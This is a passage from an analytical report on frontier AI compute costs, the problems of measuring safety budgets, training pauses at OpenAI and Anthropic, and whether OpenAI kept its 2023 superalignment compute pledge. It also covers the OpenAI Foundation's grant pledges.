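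By the same costing, the 2024 run cost $330 million to $420 million. After another year of trend growth, the largest run would cost $0.8 billion to $1 billion, so it would pass $1 billion around the end of 2025, about a year before the forecast date. If the largest runs stopped growing in 2025, as AI Futures Project suspects, that one-year lead would have disappeared. Either way, the forecast has probably come true by now. A $1 billion run would take only 2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI's president expected the company to spend on compute in 2026. This evidence is circumstantial, because a company could spend the whole $50 billion on smaller runs, experiments and serving customers.

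Dean based his forecast on the supply of chips. He expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and chip production to grow 1.65-fold, limited mainly by memory and by the advanced packaging that connects it to the processors. Together these would increase the world's stock of AI compute about 2.25-fold a year. He also expected the leading company's share of that stock to grow 1.5-fold a year, so its compute would grow about 3.4-fold. Because compute also gets cheaper, the company's spending would grow only about 2.4-fold a year. Cottier and colleagues give the same growth rate, but for the cost of a single training run rather than a whole company's spending.

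He published two versions of the spending path. He calls the one in his section on how the company uses its compute a "best guess", and he considers the one in his section on company finances better informed. He modelled the leading company on OpenAI, so the natural comparison for both is OpenAI's actual compute bill.

| Year | Finance section | Usage section | OpenAI's compute spending | Forecast error |
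|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $16bn | $12.5bn | about $16–17bn | 0 to +6%, or +28% to +36% |
| 2026 | $40bn | $30bn | about $50bn expected | +25%, or +67% |
| 2027 | $100bn | $120bn | – | – |

The finance version was almost exactly right for 2025, though Dean published it that April, after cloud companies had announced their budgets. Both versions are too low for 2026. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth in compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic, both faster than Dean expected.

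Dean seems to have erred in the other direction on the largest training run, whose size he forecast in operations (the arithmetic steps that chips perform) rather than dollars. The scenario's fictional leading company trains a model called Agent-1 with 4 × 10²⁷ operations between July 2025 and February 2026. At the prices in Dean's usage section, that would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that OpenAI used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for GPT-4.5, about a thirteenth as many. Part of the gap arises because Dean's figure also includes the reinforcement learning and other training that follow the main run. He assigned about half of all training compute to that later stage in 2025, so the main run alone would still have been nearly seven times the size of GPT-4.5's.

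AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, reached a similar verdict when it graded its own predictions for 2025. It judged compute growth "mostly on pace", except possibly for the largest training run, about which it was extremely uncertain. It had a reason to grade itself generously, but it also concluded that measurable progress overall was running at only about 65% of the predicted speed.

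### The missing cost data

An outside analyst estimating the cost of a training run needs to know the type and number of chips, how long they ran and what the developer paid for them. If the developer publishes the number of operations instead, the analyst can estimate chip hours by assuming what percentage of their peak speed the chips reached. The same number of operations takes a third more chip time at 30% of peak speed than at 40%, and Dean uses both percentages in different parts of his forecast.

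Developers have stopped publishing most of these inputs for their best models. For GPT-4.5, the number of chips and the number of operations are both outside estimates. The scores above for Cotra, the XPT forecasters, and Cottier and colleagues all depend on that training run, so an error in the estimated number of chips would affect all three.

What counts as a training run is also becoming less clear. According to AI Futures Project, outsiders generally believe that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were all trained from the same base model, although OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If they are right, an estimate of GPT-5's training cost could include only its own additional training or all the training since the base model's training began. One XPT team anticipated this problem for 2050, when it expected developers to be improving long-lived models bit by bit, so that it might no longer make sense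 to talk about a single experiment.

A company's total spending is better documented than its spending on single training runs. Of the four forecasts, only Dean's included a company total, so it is the only one that outsiders can check against something close to an accounting figure.

### Which methods did better

Expert judgement was too low by a factor of 12 to 20. Cotra's willingness-to-pay method gave a somewhat high figure for 2025 and probably too little growth after that. The trend line was about right or slightly too slow. The scenario was too low on total spending and apparently far too high on the largest training run.

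This record is not a sound basis for ranking the methods. Cotra forecast five years ahead, while Dean's forecast for 2025 covered a year that had already begun. All four methods were also tested during the same investment boom. If investors had lost interest in AI in 2023, the same methods might have made the superforecasters look sensible and Cotra reckless. Each method also has only one practitioner here, so its effect can't be separated from skill and luck.

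A fifth forecast was also too low, but by much less than the XPT's, which was off by a factor of 20. The forecasting site Metaculus resolved the earliest year of its question *What will the most expensive AI training run be* at $178 million, 39% above its users' median forecast of $127.7 million.

Results from the tournament's other questions, a larger sample, slightly favour trend lines. Individual XPT forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and there was no evidence that their pooled median did either. But many of those questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which simple rules predict well. Training costs change quickly, and different trend lines can give very different forecasts. In 2023, Epoch AI's default range for yearly growth in training spending was 34% to 91%, and a year later Cottier and colleagues measured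 140%.

The XPT miss is large enough to count against forecasting by adding a modest margin to the latest published cost. When costs more than double every year and developers announce their models months after training them, such a forecast can be out of date the day it is made.

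## How changing prices and capabilities distort the comparison

A billion dollars buys a different amount of computing in 2027 than in 2024, and the same amount of computing produces a different model. Chip prices, algorithms, the cost of running the best models and the size of the developers all change during a single plan, and some of these changes have opposite effects.

### Chips get cheaper while rents go up

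Epoch AI estimates that from 2023 to 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more computing power each year, after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), so the price of a given amount of computing power fell by about a third a year. Progress was more uneven than that interval suggests. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched from Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, to its newer Blackwell chips. Extending the earlier trend for four years gives 26% more computing power per dollar, while extending the later one gives about 16 times as much.

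These are purchase prices, which Epoch AI pairs with the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets. The series stops at the end of 2025, just before memory prices rose sharply and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen.

Developers that rent their chips, by contrast, faced rising prices in 2026. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), although most people in the industry had expected rents for older chips to fall once Blackwell arrived. Later in the year, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported market data showing that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the Blackwell B200 and 160% for the H200, a Hopper chip.

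Suppose a developer budgeted $1.49 billion to rent 100,000 H100s for a year at the October 2025 price. By March the same contract would cost $2.06 billion. If the developer then spent $1.9 billion, it would be 28% over budget and still have 8% less compute than it had planned. An outsider who saw only the spending would conclude that the developer had acquired more compute than planned.

The shortage may already be ending. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026), a personal newsletter, relays a SemiAnalysis note of 25 November that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents by up to 35%. This evidence is second-hand but fits The Information's report. If the whole market fell by 35% from the level reported earlier, a B200 would still cost 43% more to rent than it did in January.

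No single rental price suits every comparison. In mid-October, an index of completed H100 deals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) shows that the median advertised price of the newest chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 in about two years. The chips on offer changed over that time, so some of the increase probably reflects better chips. Large developers mostly rent on contracts of four or five years, so they pay an average of old and new rates, which changes much more slowly than the market price.

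### Cheaper algorithms and costlier frontier models

Better algorithms and training data let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much less, using a simple equation:

C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, the slope k measures how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Models in one family share the same training method, so k can be estimated by comparing models of different sizes within a family. Comparisons within three of Meta's families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

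The estimate is very sensitive to k. Llama 2 gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

Epoch AI's figure for chips and the central estimate for algorithms together imply that the cost of training a given capability falls to about a ninth each year. A $1 billion training run would cost roughly $110 million a year later. Across the full range of estimates for algorithms, that cost could be from $13 million to $670 million.

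Developers have used these savings to train better models instead of spending less. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year.

The costs of running models have similarly diverged. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of running each model through three benchmarks in science, mathematics and software engineering. The price of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the record holders were larger and did far more reasoning for each answer. The software result is the weakest because it rests on 13 data points and its confidence interval includes the possibility that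 the price did not fall.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the fall in price came from algorithms. They looked only at models that anyone can download and run, where competition keeps profit margins low, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining fall in price was a factor of about 3 a year. This doesn't contradict Ho and colleagues' higher estimate of 6, which is for training a model rather than running one.

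In November 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, gave investors two figures that show how ambiguous "the price of compute" can be. Prices for tokens, the units of text that AI services charge for, had fallen nearly 60% since May, as Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports. Yet customers renewing Hopper chip rentals had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate.

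### One safety budget, three measures

Developers' own growth matters most for safety pledges. OpenAI expected to triple its compute spending in 2026, and Anthropic's compute spending has recently grown even faster. A hypothetical developer spends $1 billion a year on safety compute out of $10 billion in total. It keeps the safety budget at $1 billion while its total spending triples every year and the price of compute falls 30% a year.

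| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $10bn | $30bn | $90bn |
| Safety spending | $1bn | $1bn | $1bn |
| Price of compute (now = 1) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Safety compute (now = 1) | 1 | 1.43 | 2.04 |
| Safety share | 10% | 3.3% | 1.1% |

After two years the safety budget is unchanged in dollars, but it buys twice as much compute and its share has fallen to a ninth of what it was. The developer could truthfully announce an increase in safety spending measured in compute, even though a critic could truthfully report a large cut measured by share.

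Dollars are the right measure for checking whether the developer kept a promise to spend a fixed sum. Compute is better for judging whether safety researchers can run more or larger experiments than before. Safety's share shows whether safety work is keeping pace with everything else the company does. To hold that share at 10%, this developer would need to spend $9 billion on safety in the second year.

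One practical advantage of the share is that price changes don't affect it if safety teams use the same chips as everyone else, because the top and bottom of the fraction change by the same proportion. The amount of safety compute does depend on prices. If the developer's rents had risen by 38% in the first year, as H100 contract rents did in five months, and then stayed there, its safety compute after two years would be 28% lower than at the start instead of twice as high, but the share would still be 1.1%.

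What the researchers can do with their compute budget depends on which models they study and how prices change. Suppose they spend the whole $1 billion on running models, and their costs follow the low end of both of Gundlach and colleagues' ranges. After two years, the same money would pay for 25 times as many of today's experiments on models of today's ability, but only a ninth as many tests on the newest models. These numbers are only indicative, because market prices include profit margins that a developer doesn't pay on its own models, but the gap between them is large. The second number matters more to anyone worried about the most capable models.

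Growth also means a developer has to commit to spending further ahead. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* guesses that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time it takes to build more. A developer that doubles its spending every year and signs contracts one year ahead has commitments worth twice its current annual spending. If it has to sign two years ahead, its commitments are worth six times its current annual spending (two for the first year plus four for the second). Its growth plan is the same in both cases, but comparing signed contracts with current spending would make the plan look three times as ambitious in the second.

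### Measuring what the money produces

For comparing models from different years, the most convenient scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model's ability. A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, since weak models all score near zero on a hard one and strong models all get nearly full marks on an easy one. The ECI uses Ho and colleagues' method, which links benchmarks through the models that have taken several of them. It estimates an ability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, so that

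score = σ(α(C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%, and a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

The equation doesn't fix the zero point or the size of a unit. Epoch AI sets both by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains. Only differences in points are therefore meaningful, not percentage growth in the ECI or a developer's spending divided by its best model's score.

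The best available score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason step by step before they answer. Models without that ability have improved by 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, it takes about 17 months to cover the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and over a five-year plan the best score would rise by three and a half times that gap. A developer that promises to test its frontier models in 2031 is therefore promising to test systems unlike any it has paid to test so far.

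The ECI doesn't account for what a model costs to run. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond fixed, they found that scores rose only about half as fast. So rising scores on that test partly reflect more spending per answer, and a rising ECI may too.

### When models do the research

Developers increasingly use their own models to do research, which changes how much they need to spend on staff and compute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The researchers believed that AI accounted for much of the acceleration, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

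A hypothetical safety team has 100 researchers who cost $1 million each and use $100 million of compute a year, so its ratio of compute to staff costs is one to one. A year later, each researcher also directs AI agents that use $3 million of compute. The team's compute has quadrupled to $400 million, but part of it now does work that junior staff would once have done. An outsider can't tell from the bill whether the team ran four times as many experiments or the agents spent most of their time writing code and correcting each other.

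Staff numbers become just as hard to interpret. A developer could freeze hiring in its safety team and still get more safety work done with the help of AI agents, or double the team and see safety work fall behind product work because its product teams use agents better. A rule of thumb based on 2023, such as a fixed amount of compute per researcher, is of little use for 2027.

Faster research also makes plans go out of date sooner. If models now improve twice as fast, a four-year pledge covers as much model development as an eight-year pledge would have before.

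### Pauses and delays

Safety decisions can interrupt a developer's spending trend without changing its spending plan. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for models it intended to release. Its largest planned frontier training run was also on hold. OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The company paused training again in September, and on 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

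Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the company wanted time to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions), and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Anthropic will extend it if needed.

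A delay like this probably shifts spending more than it reduces it. Anthropic still owes the minimum payments in its take-or-pay contracts, and it can't save anything within six weeks by cancelling the SpaceXAI contract, which requires 90 days' notice. Anthropic can use the chips it had set aside for pretraining to serve customers, run smaller experiments or do safety research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes the general point that slowing frontier development frees compute and leaves open what companies will do with it.

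At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's entire compute bill for six weeks is about $4.6 billion. The postponed run would have used only part of that, and Anthropic probably had to pay most of the money anyway. It could save on short-term rentals it no longer needs. A developer might also sublet its chips, as SemiAnalysis says some renters did during the shortage, though this would be less profitable in a surplus.

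The safety work also costs money. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and moved more than 100 staff to safety projects. Amodei has called the company's postponed launches "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A late launch mostly costs a developer revenue, which wouldn't appear in a compute bill, although a long enough delay could leave the developer with less money for its next contract.

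Waiting could reduce a developer's bill if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, because after six weeks it would need about 19% less compute to reach the same capability. To get that saving, though, it would have to settle for the model it originally planned, which developers have seldom done.

The pauses are hard to see in OpenAI's total spending, which still appears to be ahead of schedule for 2026. Research spending is a better place to look, but a delay can badly distort its growth rate. If a developer budgets a steady $10 billion a quarter for research and a delay pushes $2 billion into the next quarter, it spends $8 billion and then $12 billion. That is 50% growth in one quarter, or fivefold at an annual rate, although the budget never grew. The simplest correction is to add the two quarters together. Moving a run from November to January distorts annual figures in the same way,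 making the developer look cautious one year and reckless the next.

The correction works only if outsiders know when a pause began, when it ended and which work it covered. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Until the industry has such pacing, analysts have to rely on the dates companies choose to publish.

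### What the remedies cost

A short, recent baseline can easily mislead, even though it seems suited to fast change. Ho and colleagues tested whether their method would detect a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress. In simulated data it usually did so within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and 54% in the worst conditions. Spending data are much sparser than benchmark scores, with at most four figures a year for each company, which is why Anthropic's nearly tenfold growth rate between two quarters deserved so little weight. A four-quarter baseline reacts more slowly to real changes but is much less likely to show false ones.

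Ranges show uncertainty that single figures hide, but they widen quickly over time. Epoch AI's interval for chip performance per dollar implies 2.5 to 4.6 times as much computing per dollar after three years, which is still narrow enough to be useful for checking a plan. For algorithmic progress, a yearly range of 1 to 50 times becomes 1 to 2,500 times after two years. No result could fall outside that range, so a forecast based on it could never be proved wrong. It is better to leave algorithmic progress out of a spending check and treat it as a separate question about what the spending will achieve.

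Reporting a plan in dollars, chips, power and share at once makes it harder to hide a change in any one of them, but it also lets the developer emphasize whichever looks best. A company whose safety share has collapsed can point to its compute, as in the example above, and a company that received too few chips can point to how much it spent. Whoever checks the plan should therefore choose the main unit when the developer announces the plan, before anyone knows which unit will be most flattering. Converting between units also adds errors. An outsider who converts dollars to H100 hours at the advertised October price gets 22% fewer hours than one who uses the price of completed deals.

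Updating a plan often keeps it close to current prices but makes a developer's errors look small. The checker should therefore keep the first forecast, score it alongside the later ones, and count them all as one test because they predict the same outcome. Each revision should also separate changes in price from changes in quantity, as Microsoft did in its April forecast for 2026.

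## OpenAI's pledges of compute and money for safety

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to work on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The pledge's wording can be read as promising amounts of compute that differ by a factor of more than 100. When senators asked about it a year later, OpenAI said it was keeping the pledge but gave no amounts. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has since promised $25 billion with no deadline and $1 billion within a year. Those sums are easier to count, but only part of the money is for AI safety, and the Foundation hasn't said how much.

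### What OpenAI promised in 2023

OpenAI announced its new Superalignment research team on 5 July in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which states the compute pledge twice. In the summary, OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it pledged the same share of the compute it had secured so far, this time "over the next four years", to work on "superintelligence alignment".

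The words "to date" limit the pledge to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Many people understood it as a much larger promise, a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would use from then on. The South China Morning Post dropped "to date" and wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", as if the total would keep growing. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, also left out the date when he tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

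"Secured" could mean only the chips OpenAI was already using, or it could include chips that suppliers had agreed to provide later. If OpenAI's compute was growing fourfold a year and it had already contracted for everything it would use a year later, counting those contracts would make the pledge four times as large.

It is also unclear who would get the compute. The summary mentions "this effort" right after the new team, which suggests that the compute was for that team. In the body of the post, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute". Both passages give the same purpose, and OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT.

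*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, cites a source who said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The pledge could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and then most of the compute in the fourth.

### What the team received

By May 2024 Sutskever and Leike had left, and OpenAI had disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. This shortfall is measured against the 2023 total, so OpenAI's later growth can't explain it.

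OpenAI divided its chips among teams in a budget that it reassessed every quarter. The sources said the Superalignment team got far less than the promised share. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but the sources said that managers routinely refused the team's requests and that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals. The team still published some work, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

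This account is stronger than most that rest on unnamed sources, because about six people agreed on the main point and Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned within days, while one said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

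The account's main weakness is that people close to one team could see what that team received, but probably couldn't add up what the rest of the company spent on similar research.

Secondhand accounts also say that a New Yorker investigation of April 2026 gave a more precise figure, reporting that the team got 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) confirms that the investigation exists and describes it as drawing on memos in which OpenAI staff, including Sutskever, accused Altman of deception. The 1% to 2% figure remains unconfirmed and is easy to confuse with the "1% or 2%" in Fortune's article, which was one possible schedule and not a measurement.

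If the figure is right, its meaning still depends on how much compute OpenAI used in total. If OpenAI's compute grew fourfold each year, 1% to 2% of what it used during the team's ten months would equal about 2% to 4% of the July 2023 level. That would be far below 20% and a little below the 5% needed on the slower, even schedule, but it wouldn't break a promise to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year.

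### OpenAI's answer to the senators

On 22 July 2024, five members of the US Senate (2024), led by Brian Schatz, asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". Their wording also left out "to date". They asked what steps OpenAI was taking if the answer was yes, and asked for the percentage it was actually using only if the answer was no.

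OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied in a letter that the company would continue to uphold the promise, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He wrote that OpenAI had committed "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" to AI safety over several years, and that the pledge was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". Altman restated the commitment on social media on 1 August, according to NDTV (2024).

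OpenAI has a fair point about the team, since it wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. Its reply also kept the limit on the total by using the words "had secured". But "AI safety" covers much more than "superintelligence alignment". Training a current chatbot to refuse dangerous requests counts as AI safety, but in 2023 OpenAI treated such work as separate from the new effort. Compute it spends on monitoring its own AI agents in 2026 would also count under the 2024 wording, but only arguably under the original. The reply also replaced "four years" with a "multi-year period", which has no clear end.

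### How a fixed block shrinks

Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's compute grows about fourfold a year makes the choice of total much more important than it looked in 2023. If a block of compute equals a share s of the total at the start and the total then grows by a factor g each year, the block's share after t years is

s / gᵗ

With s at 20% and g at 4, the share falls to 5% after one year, 1.25% after two and 0.3% after three.

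| | July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 | July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total compute (July 2023 = 1) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Share if OpenAI promised 20% of current compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share if it promised 20% of July 2023 compute in each year | 20% | 5% | 1.25% | 0.3% | 0.08% |
| Share if it promised 5% of July 2023 compute in each year | 5% | 1.25% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 0.02% |

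Even if compute grew more slowly, tripling each year, the 20% block would shrink to 0.7% of the total after three years.

If OpenAI's compute grows smoothly at fourfold a year, the fixed 20% block comes to 0.4% of all the compute it uses over the four years, and the 5% version comes to 0.1%. Many people thought OpenAI had promised 20% of its compute as it grew, which would be 46 times as much as the fixed 20% block and 184 times as much as the 5% version.

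The fixed block looks less trivial when counted in chips. Working back from Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2023 suggests that OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100 chips in July 2023, so a fifth would be 10,000. That is 400 for each of the 25 people left on the team when it closed, and it would have cost about $216 million a year at the rental price Dean estimated for 2024. By the end of 2025, though, the same 10,000 chips were only 0.6% of OpenAI's computing power. A fifth of OpenAI's expected compute spending for 2026 would be $10 billion.

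The loosest reading requires OpenAI to use a block of that size on safety work of any kind, anywhere in the company, by July 2027. OpenAI has probably done this already or will do so easily, since a company running more than a million chips could do it without changing its plans. The strictest reading requires the Superalignment team to have had a fifth of OpenAI's compute from the start. If the sources are right, OpenAI broke that promise within ten months. The 2023 text best fits a reading between these two, in which OpenAI promised a fixed block that any team could use, but only for aligning superintelligence. Nobody outside OpenAI has the information to judge whether it has kept that version of the promise.

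Growth also lets OpenAI meet the pledge with a smaller share of its compute by waiting. Supplying the fixed block in the first year would have taken about 9% of the compute OpenAI used that year. If OpenAI supplied no compute for three years and then all four years' worth in the last, it would need only 0.6% of that year's compute, and it could honestly say that it had delivered every promised chip-hour. But OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems within the same four years, and compute that arrives in the final months is of little use for that.

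A few internal records would settle most of these questions. Someone at OpenAI must have had a total in mind in July 2023, so the first record to check is whatever document defined it and listed the contracts it included. The quarterly budgets and the refused requests would show how much compute each team asked for and received, and logs of chip use by project would show how much it used. It would be harder to decide which projects counted as superintelligence alignment. An outside accountant could check these records and publish the total, the amount used so far and the schedule for the rest without revealing anything about how OpenAI trains its models.

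### The Foundation's billions

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation received a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion, and pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience". WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, an Associated Press story, notes that the $25 billion pledge had no time frame.

The second promise came on 24 March 2026, when Taylor, the Foundation's chair, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. The $1 billion includes early spending towards the $25 billion, so the two amounts can't be added together. The word "expects" makes this a forecast, not a pledge, as the first section defines them. The OpenAI Foundation's later *Update on the People-First AI Fund* called it a "broader commitment",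 and in August the Foundation called it a "goal".

The larger pledge has no timetable, so almost any pace of spending is consistent with it. On the generous assumption that the whole first $1 billion counts towards the $25 billion, the Foundation would have to increase its spending by about 87% a year to finish in five years, by 19% a year to finish in ten, and not at all to finish in 25.

### How much of it is for AI safety

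The Foundation has not divided either amount between health and AI resilience, and resilience covers much more than the behaviour of AI systems. *Resilience in the age of AI*, which Zaremba wrote after moving from OpenAI's research side to lead the programme, names four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Only model safety corresponds to the Superalignment team's work. It includes independent testing of models and research on keeping them under human control.

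If the Foundation split the $25 billion equally between health and resilience, and the resilience half equally among the four areas, model safety would get about $3.1 billion. The equal split is only an illustration, and there are some reasons to expect less. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team saw technical alignment as the main problem, while he and his colleagues now consider it "only one part of the puzzle". In an interview for *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026), he compared AI to fire and electricity, which people can't align and have to become resilient to. But the Foundation announced on its website in September 2026 that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, had joined the board, and he may well argue for more money for model safety.

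People who think AI's worst dangers are engineered diseases and attacks on power grids would also count the first two areas as safety spending, which would triple the $3.1 billion.

### What the Foundation has announced and paid

By October 2026, about halfway through the year it had set itself, the Foundation had announced at least $530 million for identified purposes, a little over half of the $1 billion.

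| Purpose | Announced in 2026 | Amount | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences, with a focus on Alzheimer's disease | April | $100m | First grants |
| Jobs and the economic effects of AI | May | $250m | New programme |
| AI resilience, all four areas | June | over $130m | Foundation still finalising grants |
| Community nonprofits | October | $50m | 163 recipients chosen |

The first two amounts come from Heath, the third from Zaremba and the last from the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The total may be too low, because the Foundation announced other projects in September, including public health data and weather-dependent farming forecasts. It may also overstate spending within the year, since the money for a $250 million programme can easily take longer to spend.

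Resilience makes up about a quarter of the $530 million. An equal split among its four areas would give model safety about $33 million.

In August the OpenAI Foundation described itself as "well on our way" to the $1 billion but didn't say how much it had paid. It also called its team "still small" and advertised more than 20 jobs, including a head of grant operations, so its AI safety payments in 2026 may be much smaller than the announcements. The best check will be the Foundation's tax return. In March 2026 the latest one available covered 2024, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report from December on the Foundation's finances for 2025. If the next return takes as long, outsiders won't see the 2026 payments until late 2027.

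### Is $7.6 million a fair baseline?

In 2024 OpenAI's nonprofit gave away $7.6 million. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), this included $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 for superalignment research at the University of California, Berkeley. The two grants made up about 26% of the total, which is close to resilience's share of the 2026 announcements, though resilience is a broader category.

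The nonprofit's 2024 grants are poor evidence of how generous it will be now that it has a lot of money, because it had little to give away then. It took in $4,433 in contributions that year and didn't yet have the stake it received in the restructuring. So although the $1 billion is about 132 times what it gave in 2024, and the $25 billion is nearly 3,300 years of giving at that rate, those ratios mean very little.

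Other baselines give quite different answers. The nonprofit had $51 million of expenses in 2018, before OpenAI moved its main work into a for-profit company. The $1 billion is about 20 times that, but the nonprofit was then running a research laboratory, so most of its expenses weren't grants. In December 2025, after the restructuring, the Foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 community groups. The $1 billion is about 25 times that, and this is probably the fairest of the three comparisons, since the same organisation made the awards with its new resources. But it covers only one round of grants, none of which was for AI safety research. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that tax forms are a poor guide to whether OpenAI serves its charitable purpose, because the effect of its products matters as much as its finances.

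The Foundation had $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, so the promised $1 billion is about 0.6% of its assets, and the full $25 billion is 15%. The Foundation can clearly afford both on paper, but Dobler (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation ist mit 167 Milliarden Dollar die größte gemeinnützige Organisation*, cautions that little of this wealth is available as cash. To spend $25 billion, the Foundation would probably have to sell shares in OpenAI or borrow against them. That should become easier if OpenAI goes public and harder if the company's value falls, which could happen when investors doubt that it can pay for its computing contracts.

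The Foundation's grants also shouldn't count toward OpenAI's safety share. The company and the Foundation are separate corporations, and a grant for Alzheimer's research or even for independent model testing doesn't change how the company uses its own chips.

### Chips, services and money

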